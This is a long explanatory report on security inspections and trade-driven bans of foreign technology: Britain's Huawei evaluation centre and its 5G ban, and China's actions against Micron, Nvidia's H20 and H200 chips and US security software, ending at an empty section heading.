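Britain inspected Huawei's products for almost ten years before it banned the company from 5G. Huawei became prominent there in 2004, when it won work on a major network upgrade at BT, the former state phone company. It later sold equipment to most of the country's large operators. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on safeguards, and that November the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre remains the fullest public attempt to settle a security allegation by examining the products.

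### Who ran the centre and who paid

Huawei owned the centre and fully funded it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The inspectors worked for Huawei, but they needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored their applications. Andy Hopkins, who managed the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

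Huawei paid the centre's inspectors, which created a conflict of interest, and in 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for an urgent review. The government responded by creating the Oversight Board in early 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone, and GCHQ had the final say in disagreements. In 2016 GCHQ set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also run by Martin, which took over technical direction of the inspections.

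Ernst & Young audited the centre each year for interference by Huawei's headquarters in its budget, staffing or reporting, and found no major problem. The Board's reports are better evidence of the centre's independence than the audits, because Huawei's representatives agreed to findings that badly damaged the company.

With fewer than 40 staff, the centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. It also tested groups of products set up as they would be in a particular operator's network. Inspectors normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 they found a flaw so serious that they delayed giving Huawei the full details to let British operators protect themselves first.

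### Binary equivalence

Programmers write *source code*, which a program called a compiler translates into a *binary*, the machine instructions that run on the equipment. Inspectors prefer to look for flaws in source code because a binary is much harder to understand, but operators install binaries. If Huawei sent one set of code to Banbury and built its products from another, even by accident, a clean inspection would prove little about the equipment in British networks.

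*Binary equivalence* is the test that closes this gap. It works as follows:

1. Huawei hands over the complete source code for one version of a product, along with the tools and settings it used to build that version.
2. The inspectors use them to build the product themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one Huawei released to customers. The two need not be identical, since a build may record the time it ran, for example, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.
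4. They check that British operators are running that same release.

If all four steps succeed, the inspectors have read the code that runs in the network. They still have to judge the code's quality and trust the tools used to build it. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Inspectors who rebuilt a product with such a compiler would reproduce the backdoor and see a perfect match.

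The centre first attempted the test in 2011 and could not get past the first step. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features British operators had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, three months ahead of schedule. Every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), so the inspectors had worked from incomplete code for about their first six years. The Board knew of the problem by 2017 but still declared the risks sufficiently mitigated that year in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

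With access to the full code, the inspectors found that Huawei could not reliably rebuild the software for its own products. Its engineers built software on machines that still held files from earlier builds, and some of their compilers could produce different output from the same input. A mismatch between two binaries therefore did not necessarily mean that their source code differed. Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial, and by mid-2018 they could repeatably build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators did not have.

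By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. The NCSC doubted that this progress would last, because Huawei was treating the work as a special project for Britain instead of changing how it built software. Huawei was also supplying five versions of its 5G base station software to four British operators, and the inspectors had to analyse each version separately.

The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the equipment in use. This is a fair objection to any test that finds no faults, but it applies less to the faults the inspectors found. They could confirm some of those in the binaries, and operators had to repair them in live networks.

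### What the inspectors found

In July 2018 the Board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei. One main reason was the failure to show binary equivalence. The other was that many Huawei products used another company's operating system. Its maker would end regular support in 2020, but some of the products would stay in service for years longer.

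The next report was much harsher. In its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the HCSEC Oversight Board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, and said Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. The inspectors had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018.

The Board reported that one version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four releases, plus 304 partial copies from 14 releases. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, the manufacturer has to find and fix every copy, which is close to impossible with this many copies. A later version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

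The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy data without checking that it fits, a common source of vulnerabilities. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11 percent of one kind of copying call and about 22 percent of another used the unsafe version. In some places, programmers had redefined a function with a safe name so that it ran the unsafe one. The Board suspected that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

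Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years changing how it wrote software. The Board replied that this was only an initial budget for activities the company had not yet specified. The Board had already asked for a repair plan for the 4G base station, rejected the first one, and seen no real progress four weeks later.

The next two reports recorded better repairs but little improvement in the way Huawei worked. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off other protections. By the end of that year Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 percent of the circuit boards that ran the ageing operating system. In 2020 they updated or replaced another 35 percent, and Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, according to the HCSEC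 Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Even so, the Board saw "no overall improvement" during 2020 towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. It attributed them to poor basic engineering and warned that many kinds of attackers could exploit them. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited them in Britain.

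### Carelessness or concealment

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) argued that the findings supported American concerns, even though the Board had ruled out state interference as the cause. One American official called such flaws potential "bug doors", meaning backdoors that look like ordinary mistakes.

Huawei's record partly supports this reading. British officials had demanded better control of its software builds since 2010, and in 2016 the company rejected findings by the centre that later proved correct. The disguised unsafe functions also show that some developers were willing to mislead a reviewer.

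There are stronger reasons to think the cause was carelessness. A vulnerability that has been public since 2006 makes a poor backdoor, because American or Russian hackers can use it as easily as Chinese ones. Huawei's equipment also carries much of China's own traffic, so Beijing would have weakened its own networks by planting flaws. And the disorder ran through product after product, as one would expect from a company that grew very fast and put features ahead of maintenance. Someone could still have planted one deliberate flaw among the hundreds of accidental ones, and the disorder would have made it easy to hide.

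Huawei treated the reports as ordinary criticism of its engineering. "We are grateful for this feedback," a spokesman said of the 2018 report, according to ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018). The company also had a good argument about fairness, because no Western supplier had opened its code to a comparable public inspection. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, said in 2019 that Huawei's security was shoddy and its rivals' less so. He may well have been right, but the public can't check his comparison because there are no equivalent reports on Ericsson or Nokia.

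### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

These findings did not at first lead Britain to exclude Huawei. In January 2020 the NCSC (2020) published advice limiting the use of high-risk vendors. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2020), the NCSC classed Huawei as high-risk because of its large market share, its exposure to Chinese law, China's history of cyberattacks, its poor engineering and the American trade restrictions. Only the point about engineering depended much on the centre's work. Operators could still use Huawei equipment outside the network core if the NCSC had a plan for managing the risk. The Banbury inspections were an essential part of that plan.

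In May 2020 the United States introduced the Huawei version of its foreign direct product rule, which threatened the company's supply of chips. The NCSC concluded that the rule also caused problems for the inspections. One was that the centre belonged to a company on the Entity List, so sending it Huawei's products or designs could breach American rules. Huawei and the NCSC solved that problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

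The harder problem was that Huawei would have to change its products. Huawei said it would not break the American rules, and if it did, Washington might cut off even its ability to maintain existing equipment. It could buy standard processors from other companies, but would have to fit them into equipment designed around its own chips. The NCSC did not trust Huawei's engineers to do this safely, and thought Washington could easily block such purchases as well. Huawei could also try to make chips without American technology, but the NCSC expected this would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have to examine new design tools and manufacturing methods as well as the finished software. The NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the new equipment.

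It therefore advised operators not to buy the redesigned 5G equipment. It made a temporary exception for fibre broadband, where excluding Huawei would have left Nokia as the only established supplier. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government announced on 14 July 2020 that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027.

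Huawei asked for more time. Verdict quoted a representative as saying the company had found ways around the 2019 listing within about six months, without interrupting supply, and hoped to have at least some solutions to the new rule later in 2020. The NCSC replied, in effect, that operators were making long-term purchases and could not wait.

The government also faced political pressure for a ban. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had voted against their own government to demand one. The Council on Foreign Relations attributed the reversal to the American sanctions and to the political climate after COVID-19 and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei the decision was partly geopolitical and followed heavy pressure from President Trump.

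The technical explanation accounts well for the timing and the ban on new purchases, but less well for the removal order. The NCSC's published analysis still included existing 5G equipment in its plan for managing the risk, and it warned that quickly removing Huawei from all British networks would be more dangerous than leaving it in place. A seven-year deadline for 5G alone avoids most of that danger, but the analysis did not call for one. The Oversight Board noted that it had no input into the 2020 decisions. The US government had long argued that Britain could not manage the risk from Huawei by inspection, and US sanctions did much to make that true.

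### Parliament's allegation of collusion

In *The Security of 5G*, published in October 2020, the House of Commons Defence Committee made the much more serious accusation that there was clear evidence of collusion between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party. A venture capitalist told the committee that the Chinese state had financed Huawei's growth with about $75 billion over three years, and a researcher said the company had taken part in intelligence work. The committee wanted ministers to consider bringing the removal deadline forward to 2025. Huawei dismissed the report as opinion rather than fact.

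The committee and the NCSC could both be right because they were answering different questions. The NCSC examined defects in Huawei's code and said the Chinese state had not caused them. The committee was concerned with Huawei's ownership, funding and political ties. Its evidence on state support is relevant to whether Huawei competed fairly and whether it could refuse an order from Beijing. But the committee published no technical finding that anyone had tampered with British equipment, and much of its case depended on testimony that outsiders cannot check. "Collusion" suggests a joint act against Britain, and there was little public evidence of one.

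### Removal and the 2027 deadline

The 2020 decision became legally binding in October 2022, when ministers issued directions to 35 operators under a new telecom security law. Ministers kept the 2027 deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks but gave operators until the end of 2023, 11 months longer than planned, to remove it from their core networks. BT missed the later deadline, though by then it had moved nearly all its core traffic to other equipment. The directions also let Huawei keep up to 35 percent of fibre access networks.

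In early December 2026, operators have just under 13 months left to finish the 5G work. Replacing radio equipment takes longer than replacing the core, since engineers have to visit thousands of masts and keep the service running. Outsiders have little information for judging whether every operator will finish on time, because operators answer to the government rather than the public for their progress.

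### What the centre could establish

The inspectors could show that Huawei's software was badly made and describe its flaws in enough detail for operators to protect themselves. The NCSC knew the products well enough in 2019 to order Huawei to rewrite part of its broadband software. The Board believed this knowledge made British networks easier to defend, and presented the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the system was working.

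That knowledge depended on Huawei's cooperation. The company supplied the code and the money, and its headquarters had to renew the written authority that let the centre's director manage the staff and budget. In December 2020 the renewal came late. That year a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine, and the Board objected.

Even with full cooperation, the inspectors could not have settled the concern about Beijing's power over Huawei. They published no evidence of a deliberate backdoor, but they could not rule one out across millions of lines of disorganized code. For the eight builds they had matched by the end of 2019, they could at least confirm that the code they had was the code running in British networks.

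## Micron and Nvidia's H20: China's security reviews of US chips

Chinese regulators also examine foreign technology for security risks, but they publish far less than the British inspectors in Banbury did. In 2023 the CAC put Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, through a formal cybersecurity review and then told operators of sensitive networks to stop buying from the company. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. A summons is a much milder legal step, but Nvidia went on to sell almost no H20s in China.

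### How a cybersecurity review works

China's National Security Law of 2015 gave the state a general power to review technology that might affect national security. The Cybersecurity Law, passed a year later, applied that power to purchases by operators of "critical information infrastructure". This broad category could include companies in telecoms, transport and finance, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*.

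Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)*, translated the current rules, which took effect in February 2022. Thirteen agencies take part, led by the CAC. They include the police and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They also include the two main agencies for industrial policy: the industry ministry, known as MIIT, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy. An ordinary review goes as follows:

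1. An infrastructure operator that wants to buy a product considers whether it could affect national security. If it could, the operator files the contract and its own risk analysis with the Cybersecurity Review Office, which is part of the CAC.
2. The office decides within 10 working days whether to open a review.
3. It then has 30 working days, or 45 in a complex case, to draft a conclusion and send it to the other agencies.
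4. The agencies reply within 15 working days. If they agree, the office gives the operator its conclusion in writing.
5. If they disagree, the office starts a special review, which normally takes up to 90 working days. The Communist Party's central cybersecurity commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, must approve the result.

The agencies can also start a review without any filing, if the party commission agrees.

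Reviewers consider whether someone could use a product to take control of infrastructure or destroy it, whether "political, diplomatic, and trade factors" might interrupt its supply, and whether the supplier obeys Chinese law. Even a product with no security flaws can therefore fail the review. The buyer must also get the supplier to promise not to cut off supplies or support without reasonable grounds. An American chip company can't be sure of keeping that promise, because the US government can order it to stop shipping at any time. Each new American export control thus gives Chinese reviewers another lawful reason to reject American chips.

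The rules do not require the CAC to publish anything. The written conclusion goes to "the party", defined as the infrastructure operator or online platform under review, so the supplier has no clear right even to a private explanation. A supplier that suspects bias can complain to the review office or to another government department, but the rules provide no appeal to an independent body.

Chinese companies can face these reviews too. The first review that the CAC made public, in July 2021, was of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had listed its shares in New York two days earlier. According to *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology law, the published rules gave no clear grounds for that review. The CAC later added a rule on foreign listings, and DiDi eventually paid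 a fine of 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. The case is evidence that the system does not exist only to keep foreigners out, and it shows that the CAC does not feel closely bound by its own published procedure.

### Micron in 2023

The CAC announced its review of Micron on 31 March 2023, in a notice of a few lines. It cited the security of the infrastructure supply chain and the danger of hidden problems in the products, but did not name a product or describe a problem. At the time, Micron earned more than 10 percent of its revenue in China, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023).

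DigiChina found it hard to fit the notice to the ordinary procedure, in which a buyer files for review of a particular product for a particular use, because the CAC was reviewing everything Micron sold in China. The agencies most likely used their power to start a review themselves, in which case the party commission approved it in advance.

On 21 May the CAC said that Micron's products had "serious network security risks", in the wording of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). The CAC ordered infrastructure operators to stop buying them. The South China Morning Post noted that the regulator did not specify the risks or the products. A US Commerce Department spokesperson said the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Neither government offered technical evidence that could be checked. The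 review took 51 days, well within the ordinary time limits, which suggests that none of the agencies objected strongly enough to force a special review.

The order covered new purchases but did not require operators to remove Micron chips they already had, as McKay (2023) reported for the trade publication IT Brew. That is odd if the installed chips were a serious danger, although Western governments also gave operators years to remove Huawei equipment. Some operators removed Micron's products anyway, according to Geopolitechs, and companies the order did not cover became wary of buying them.

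There was at least one documented reason to worry about Micron's products. Memory chips mostly store data, but Micron also makes solid-state drives, which contain a small processor running its own software. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a group of hackers, widely believed to belong to the NSA, who could rewrite this kind of software on drives from about a dozen manufacturers, including Micron, Samsung and Toshiba. The CAC announced no review of Samsung or Toshiba.

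The timing suggests that the ban on Micron was linked to a dispute over chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of equipment for making advanced memory. That December it put Yangtze Memory, China's leading producer of flash memory and a rival of Micron, on the Entity List. Chinese media accused Micron of lobbying for such measures. Some resentment was older, as Micron had accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, of stealing its designs, and the United States listed Jinhua in 2018. The CAC announced its finding on the last day of a summit in Hiroshima where the G7 countries criticised economic coercion. Three days later China's government defended the ban and accused Washington of coercion in turn (McDonald, 2023, *'This is economic coercion and is unacceptable'*).

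Most people outside China took the ban as retaliation. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whose commentary DigiChina summarised, also connected the review to American export rules. He argued that the rules had changed so often, and disrupted chip supplies so badly, that buying from an American supplier had become a risk, which is a reason that fits the Chinese legal criteria. A Chinese official could sincerely believe this, so the ban and its timing fit either explanation. Hong's argument does not explain why the CAC cited risks in Micron's products instead of the risk of an American embargo.

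Micron was easier for Chinese buyers to replace than most American chip suppliers, because Samsung and SK Hynix sold similar memory. The two South Korean companies were the most likely to benefit immediately. The Financial Times had reported in April 2023 that Washington wanted Seoul to discourage them from filling the gap. China's own producers, Yangtze Memory and CXMT, could not yet replace Micron's whole product range.

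A comparison with Intel suggests that the ease of replacing a company's chips affected whether the government acted against it. In October 2024 an officially backed cybersecurity association called for a review of Intel, alleging that its products had frequent vulnerabilities and that a management system inside its processors was a backdoor. These allegations were more specific than anything the CAC had published about Micron, but the government took no substantial action, according to Geopolitechs. Chinese data centres ran largely on Intel processors, which were harder to replace than Micron's chips.

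Micron lost sales well beyond the infrastructure operators that the CAC had named. In June 2023 it estimated that customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of those sales were at risk. It nonetheless announced a 4.3 billion yuan investment in its packaging plant in Xi'an that month, and Chinese officials later encouraged it to invest more. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered from the ban. It planned to keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers, and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad. Micron therefore missed most of the boom in Chinese data centres, which benefited South Korean suppliers and, increasingly, Yangtze Memory and CXMT.

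### The H20 from April to September 2025

The American government was the first to block the H20. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the chip to China needed a licence. Nvidia said the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders with suppliers that it no longer needed.

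Nvidia announced on 14 July that the Trump administration had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the decision on CNBC the next day. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by Quartz. Lutnick also told Reuters that the reversal was part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. China's commerce ministry denied that Beijing had asked for it.

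The United States had restricted the chip on security grounds in April and cleared it for export in July during trade talks, without publicly explaining why the supercomputer risk no longer justified the restriction. Members of Congress from both parties objected. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), senior Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick that the H20 gave China abilities that its own chips could not. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the ban had been right.

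Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20 chips from TSMC because demand in China exceeded its stock, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025).

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

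The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July, citing calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies "have matured". The quotations are from Xinhua's official English report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

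Neither ground concerned what was inside the H20. The lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would have required tracking mechanisms in future exports, but Congress had not passed it. If Nvidia's chips already had such functions, the bill would have been largely unnecessary. The experts' alleged statement was about whether the technology was ready, not whether Nvidia had installed it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who sponsored the bill, had similarly said, "I know that we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands.

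Under Chinese law, officials can summon a company when they believe they have found a significant security risk. A summons is separate from a cybersecurity review and is not itself a penalty. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company under the relevant provisions at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. It considered a formal review the greater threat, because failing one would bar infrastructure operators from buying the H20, as had happened with Micron's products. The CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents but did not publish what the company sent.

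### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, and in August published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It mainly argued that hackers could learn to operate a kill switch and use it to disable hospital scanners or air-traffic systems as well as Chinese data centres. It rejected the comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them. Nvidia likened a switch wired into a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

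Nvidia addressed its reply to Washington as much as to Beijing, and used much of it to argue against American proposals for built-in controls, which would have made its chips harder to sell everywhere. The reply is good evidence that Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in not building a kill switch, but it contained no test results and did not explain how a customer could confirm that the H20 lacked one.

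Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993, designed so that officials could unlock its users' communications. Nvidia's point was that researchers found serious flaws in it and the project failed. But the example also helps the Chinese side a little, because a Chinese official could cite it as proof that the American government had once asked industry to put a backdoor in a chip, though it did so openly.

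### The pressure on buyers

Chinese state media took up the allegation. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, wrote that Nvidia could shut chips down through a hardware backdoor. The account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

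Meanwhile, officials were privately sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to people familiar with the notices cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Financial Times then reported that the CAC, NDRC and MIIT had acted together to hold back purchases, and that some technology companies had stopped or cut their orders.

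Washington was also holding up sales. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. But by the end of the month officials had not published a regulation for the payments, according to Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Egypt Independent reported that Nvidia had been unable to ship to licensed customers for this reason. Kress thought the company could still sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political tensions eased.

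They did not ease. Nvidia's next annual report, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, put total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, less than the company had been selling every two days before the April ban. The missing American regulation may explain the first weeks of delay, but it does not easily explain the later months, when Nvidia held licences and some chips reached customers. Kress said in November that large orders had never arrived. By November 2026, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data centre processors in China in its forecasts, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

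In September 2025 the CAC went beyond the H20 and told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Baidu, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025). Days earlier, China's market regulator had found that Nvidia had violated antitrust law. Within seven weeks, Nvidia had faced a backdoor allegation, private guidance against its products and an antitrust finding, each on a different legal basis.

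### The evidence about the chip

The CAC has not published a test of the H20, any suspicious code, or a circuit with an undisclosed function. Yuyuan Tantian drew on American policy research about hardware controls to describe how a company could build a remote shutdown into a chip, but gave no proof that Nvidia had done so. No independent engineer is publicly known to have found a backdoor or kill switch in the H20, but this offers limited reassurance because very few people have the equipment to search a modern processor for one.

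The evidence since the summons concerns related technology. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that data centre operators could install to monitor their chips. The software would use security features already in the hardware, and Reuters reported that it could help show which country a chip was in. This partly supports the CAC's claim that tracking technology was mature, but not its claim about remote shutdown. Security researchers also kept finding ordinary vulnerabilities in Nvidia's products in 2025, including one in the software that lets several customers share a server. Nvidia published fixes for it, as one would expect with an accidental flaw.

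### Fear of a remote shutdown

Chinese officials had reason to worry about a backdoor even without finding one. American politicians were openly discussing controls inside chips, and the White House had just adopted the idea of location checks. Nvidia supplies and regularly updates the software its processors need, so the Australian argument about Huawei applies almost unchanged. The Snowden documents had also shown NSA staff opening parcels of American network equipment bound for foreign customers and installing implants. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, not in Nvidia's chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

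The guidance to buyers partly fits this fear, because it was strictest for government and security work, where a shutdown would do the most harm. The timing also fits, because the CAC let Chinese companies buy billions of dollars' worth of H20s before April, and the tracking bill and the Action Plan came later.

Security concerns explain the treatment of chips already in China less well. Chinese data centres held very large numbers of H20s and older Nvidia processors, and there is no public sign that the government ordered their removal. If Nvidia could turn off new H20s, it could presumably turn off the old ones too. A government might reasonably stop adding to a risk before it is ready to remove it, as Britain did with Huawei, but Britain also announced a date for removal.

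### Support for Chinese chipmakers

The Chinese government wanted domestic companies to buy domestic chips before anyone mentioned a backdoor in the H20. In March 2025, five months before Yuyuan Tantian called the chip bad for the environment, the Financial Times reported that the NDRC was advising data centres to use chips that met energy-efficiency rules, which the H20 did not. Officials therefore had a reason to steer buyers away from the H20 that was unrelated to remote control, and they returned to it alongside the security allegation.

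The action against the RTX Pro 6000D is stronger evidence of an industrial motive. No official publicly alleged a backdoor in that chip. According to the Financial Times, regulators had recently asked Chinese chipmakers to compare their processors with the Nvidia products sold there, and had concluded that the Chinese ones were as good or better. If that account is right, officials were considering whether Chinese companies could manage without Nvidia, which is a question of industrial policy. Investors drew the same conclusion, and shares in Chinese chipmakers rose after the reports.

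The policy hurt Chinese AI developers, though. DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei processors, which delayed the model, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Huawei also could not make enough chips to meet demand. If the Chinese government had cared only about winning the AI race in 2025, it would have let companies buy H20s, but it might have accepted the delay to give Huawei customers and revenue if it expected the United States to cut off supplies again.

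That last argument is as much about security as about industry. The United States had stopped H20 sales overnight in April without a kill switch. Anyone in Beijing who drew a lesson from this would have favoured Chinese chips, whether or not they believed the backdoor allegation. So although industrial policy explains well why the pressure on buyers was so broad, it does not show that officials invented their security concerns.

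### A reply to Lutnick

Two people with knowledge of the decisions told the Financial Times, as quoted by the newsletter Arpu, that some of China's senior leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". Policymakers then looked for ways to restrict purchases of the H20. The word "addicted" was an especially bad choice because, as Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* pointed out, it has cultural undertones in China, where schoolchildren learn how British merchants sold opium to the country in the nineteenth century. The Ministry of State Security's warning came six days after the interview, and the summons ten days after that.

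This account is plausible but depends on two unnamed people, and the CAC's statement did not mention Lutnick. His remarks could not have caused the energy rules or the Micron ban, which came earlier. They more likely affected the campaign's timing and force than its direction. The date also had a simpler diplomatic reason. American and Chinese negotiators had met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July to discuss extending a tariff truce, so the summons gave Beijing something to bargain with.

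Lutnick, the minister in charge of American export controls, had said publicly that the purpose of selling the H20 was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A Chinese reviewer could treat that as a supply risk even without taking offence at it. The statement was arguably Beijing's best evidence in the whole affair, but the CAC left it out and cited unnamed experts instead.

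### The January 2026 order on security software

On 14 January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities, over similar security concerns, had told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and VMware, which is owned by the American chip and software company Broadcom. According to people briefed on the order, officials were concerned that the programs could collect confidential information and send it abroad. The authorities published neither the order nor any finding about a particular program.

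The concern is easier to defend for this software than for memory chips. A security program needs access to almost everything on the computer it protects, and its maker updates it constantly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. The accident showed what a deliberate update could do. The United States had used similar reasoning a month earlier, when the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software because the Russian government could give the company orders.

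The choice of suppliers is harder to explain on those grounds. Several companies on the list, including CrowdStrike, said they did not sell to China, so Chinese officials had probably not chosen them by inspecting products in use. Some were better known in Beijing for their reports on Chinese hackers. In February Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Palo Alto Networks had removed a reference to China from its account of a large hacking campaign because it feared retaliation. Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and 360 stood to gain customers, although the government had been urging state bodies to replace foreign software for years and these companies already held most of that market.

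## Nvidia's H200: licensed by Washington, held back by Beijing

In the same week as the order on security software, both governments acted on another Nvidia chip, the H200, which the United States had until then barred from China. On 8 December 2025, weeks after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that American companies could sell it there in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. BIS issued the detailed terms on 13 January 2026. A day later, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the H200 could not enter the country.

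Neither government had publicly alleged a fault in the chip. Washington worried about what Chinese buyers might do with it, while Beijing's concern, to the extent its officials explained it, was becoming dependent on it.

### Washington's conditions

Nvidia gets the case-by-case review that the January rule offers only if it certifies several things and supplies the data behind them. BIS sets out the main ones:

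1. **Supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users.
2. **Volume.** The combined processing performance of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received of the same product since it went on sale.
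3. **Buyers.** The chips must not go to a military or intelligence user or to a company on the Entity List. The exporter describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers.
4. **Remote users.** If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter lists the intended users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass a model trained on the chips to a user missing from the licence unless BIS agrees.
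5. **Testing.** A laboratory in the United States checks a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

The volume cap is generous to older chips. Nvidia has sold the H200 in America since 2024, and those sales still count in setting the cap after American customers move on to newer chips. Read literally, the cap also ends the practice of designing chips only for China, which produced the H20. The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so a chip with no American sales could not be sold to China.

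The supply condition protects American buyers from a shortage, which makes it look like industrial policy. BIS presents it as a security measure, arguing that China's computing capability should not overtake America's and that exports should not use up factory capacity America relies on. The agency exempted the rule from a White House order on cutting regulation because its main benefit was to national security. Export control law let BIS skip the usual public comment period, so outsiders had no formal chance to challenge that reasoning before the rule took effect.

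The conditions on buyers and remote users do most to address the stated danger, but they are the hardest to enforce. Nvidia has to rely on what Chinese companies tell it about their customers. BIS promises to verify the certifications however it thinks appropriate, but American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. Some blacklisted Chinese buyers have reportedly obtained H200s without a licence.

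### What the laboratory measures

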